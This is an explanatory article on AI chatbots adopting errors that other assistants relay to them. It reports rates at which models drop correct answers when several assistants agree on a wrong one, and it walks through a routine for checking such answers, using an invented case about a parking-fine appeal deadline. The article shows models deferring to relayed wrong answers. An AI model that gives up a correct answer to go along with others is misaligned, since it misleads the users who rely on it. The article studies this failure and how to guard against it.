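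Showing the second system a competing answer can help if that answer is right. When one of the four assistants gave the correct answer, models adopted the majority's error in 15% of MMLU cases, compared with 23% when all four were wrong. On short factual questions without answer options, the rate fell from 71% to 55%. Part of the drop may have come from having one fewer wrong assistant, but a dissenter with a different wrong answer did little to help models resist the error.

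Hussain and Nielbo recommend checking claims against outside evidence, as do Qu and colleagues, but neither team tested it. The argument for it is strong, because outside evidence can show which answer is right, whereas an instruction to stand firm adds no information about the question. Hussain and Nielbo's results also suggest that checking would be most useful for numbers and dates. On the short factual questions, models faced with four wrong assistants gave up correct answers more often when the answer was a number (78%) or a date (74%) than when it was a person's name (60%). Users can often look up a date in a minute, and models can rarely work one out by reasoning.

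### One relay, rewritten

Suppose ChatGPT wrongly tells a user that she has 14 days to appeal a parking fine. She then asks another chatbot, "ChatGPT says I have 14 days to appeal my parking fine. Can you help me plan the appeal?" The second system could write a sensible plan around the wrong deadline, because she hasn't asked whether it is right.

She could do this instead. The times are rough guesses.

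| Step | What she does | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Ask blind | In a new conversation with memory off, she asks the second system how long she has to appeal a parking fine in her city, and which rule sets the deadline. | 1 minute |
| Compare reasons, if the answers differ | In another new conversation, she pastes both answers and their reasons as "Answer A" and "Answer B". She asks which rule each relies on and whether the rule supports it. | 2 minutes |
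| Check the record, if the answers differ | She opens the city's website and reads the rule. | 2 minutes |

In this invented case, the blind answer is 28 days. The comparison suggests that the first system confused the deadline for appealing with the 14-day deadline for paying at a discount, and the city's website confirms this.

The blind question takes about as long as the original relay, so the routine takes extra time only when the answers differ, which happened 336 times in the earlier example of 1,000 questions. At four minutes each, those cases add an average of about 1.3 minutes per claim. She could save two of the four minutes by going straight to the website. Comparing reasons is more useful when she doesn't know what to look for or when no single page answers the question. None of these studies tested comparing reasons in this form. Judging by Hussain and Nielbo's results, it should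 work better for a calculation than for a deadline that a model has to recall.

The routine misses errors that both systems make. If both say 14 days, she stops after the first step and never opens the website. In the earlier example, this would happen on 24 of the 1,000 questions if the systems' errors were independent, and on about 62 if their correlation was 0.4. If a mistake would have serious consequences, checking the website is worth the two extra minutes even when the systems agree.

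Sometimes the systems also give two different wrong answers, as they do on another 16 questions in that example, or about 42 if their errors are correlated. Comparing their reasons may then lead her to choose the wrong answer with the better argument, so she still needs to check the record, which may also be out of date. The first step also isn't blind if she asks, "Do I really only have 14 days to appeal?", because the question reveals the first system's answer.
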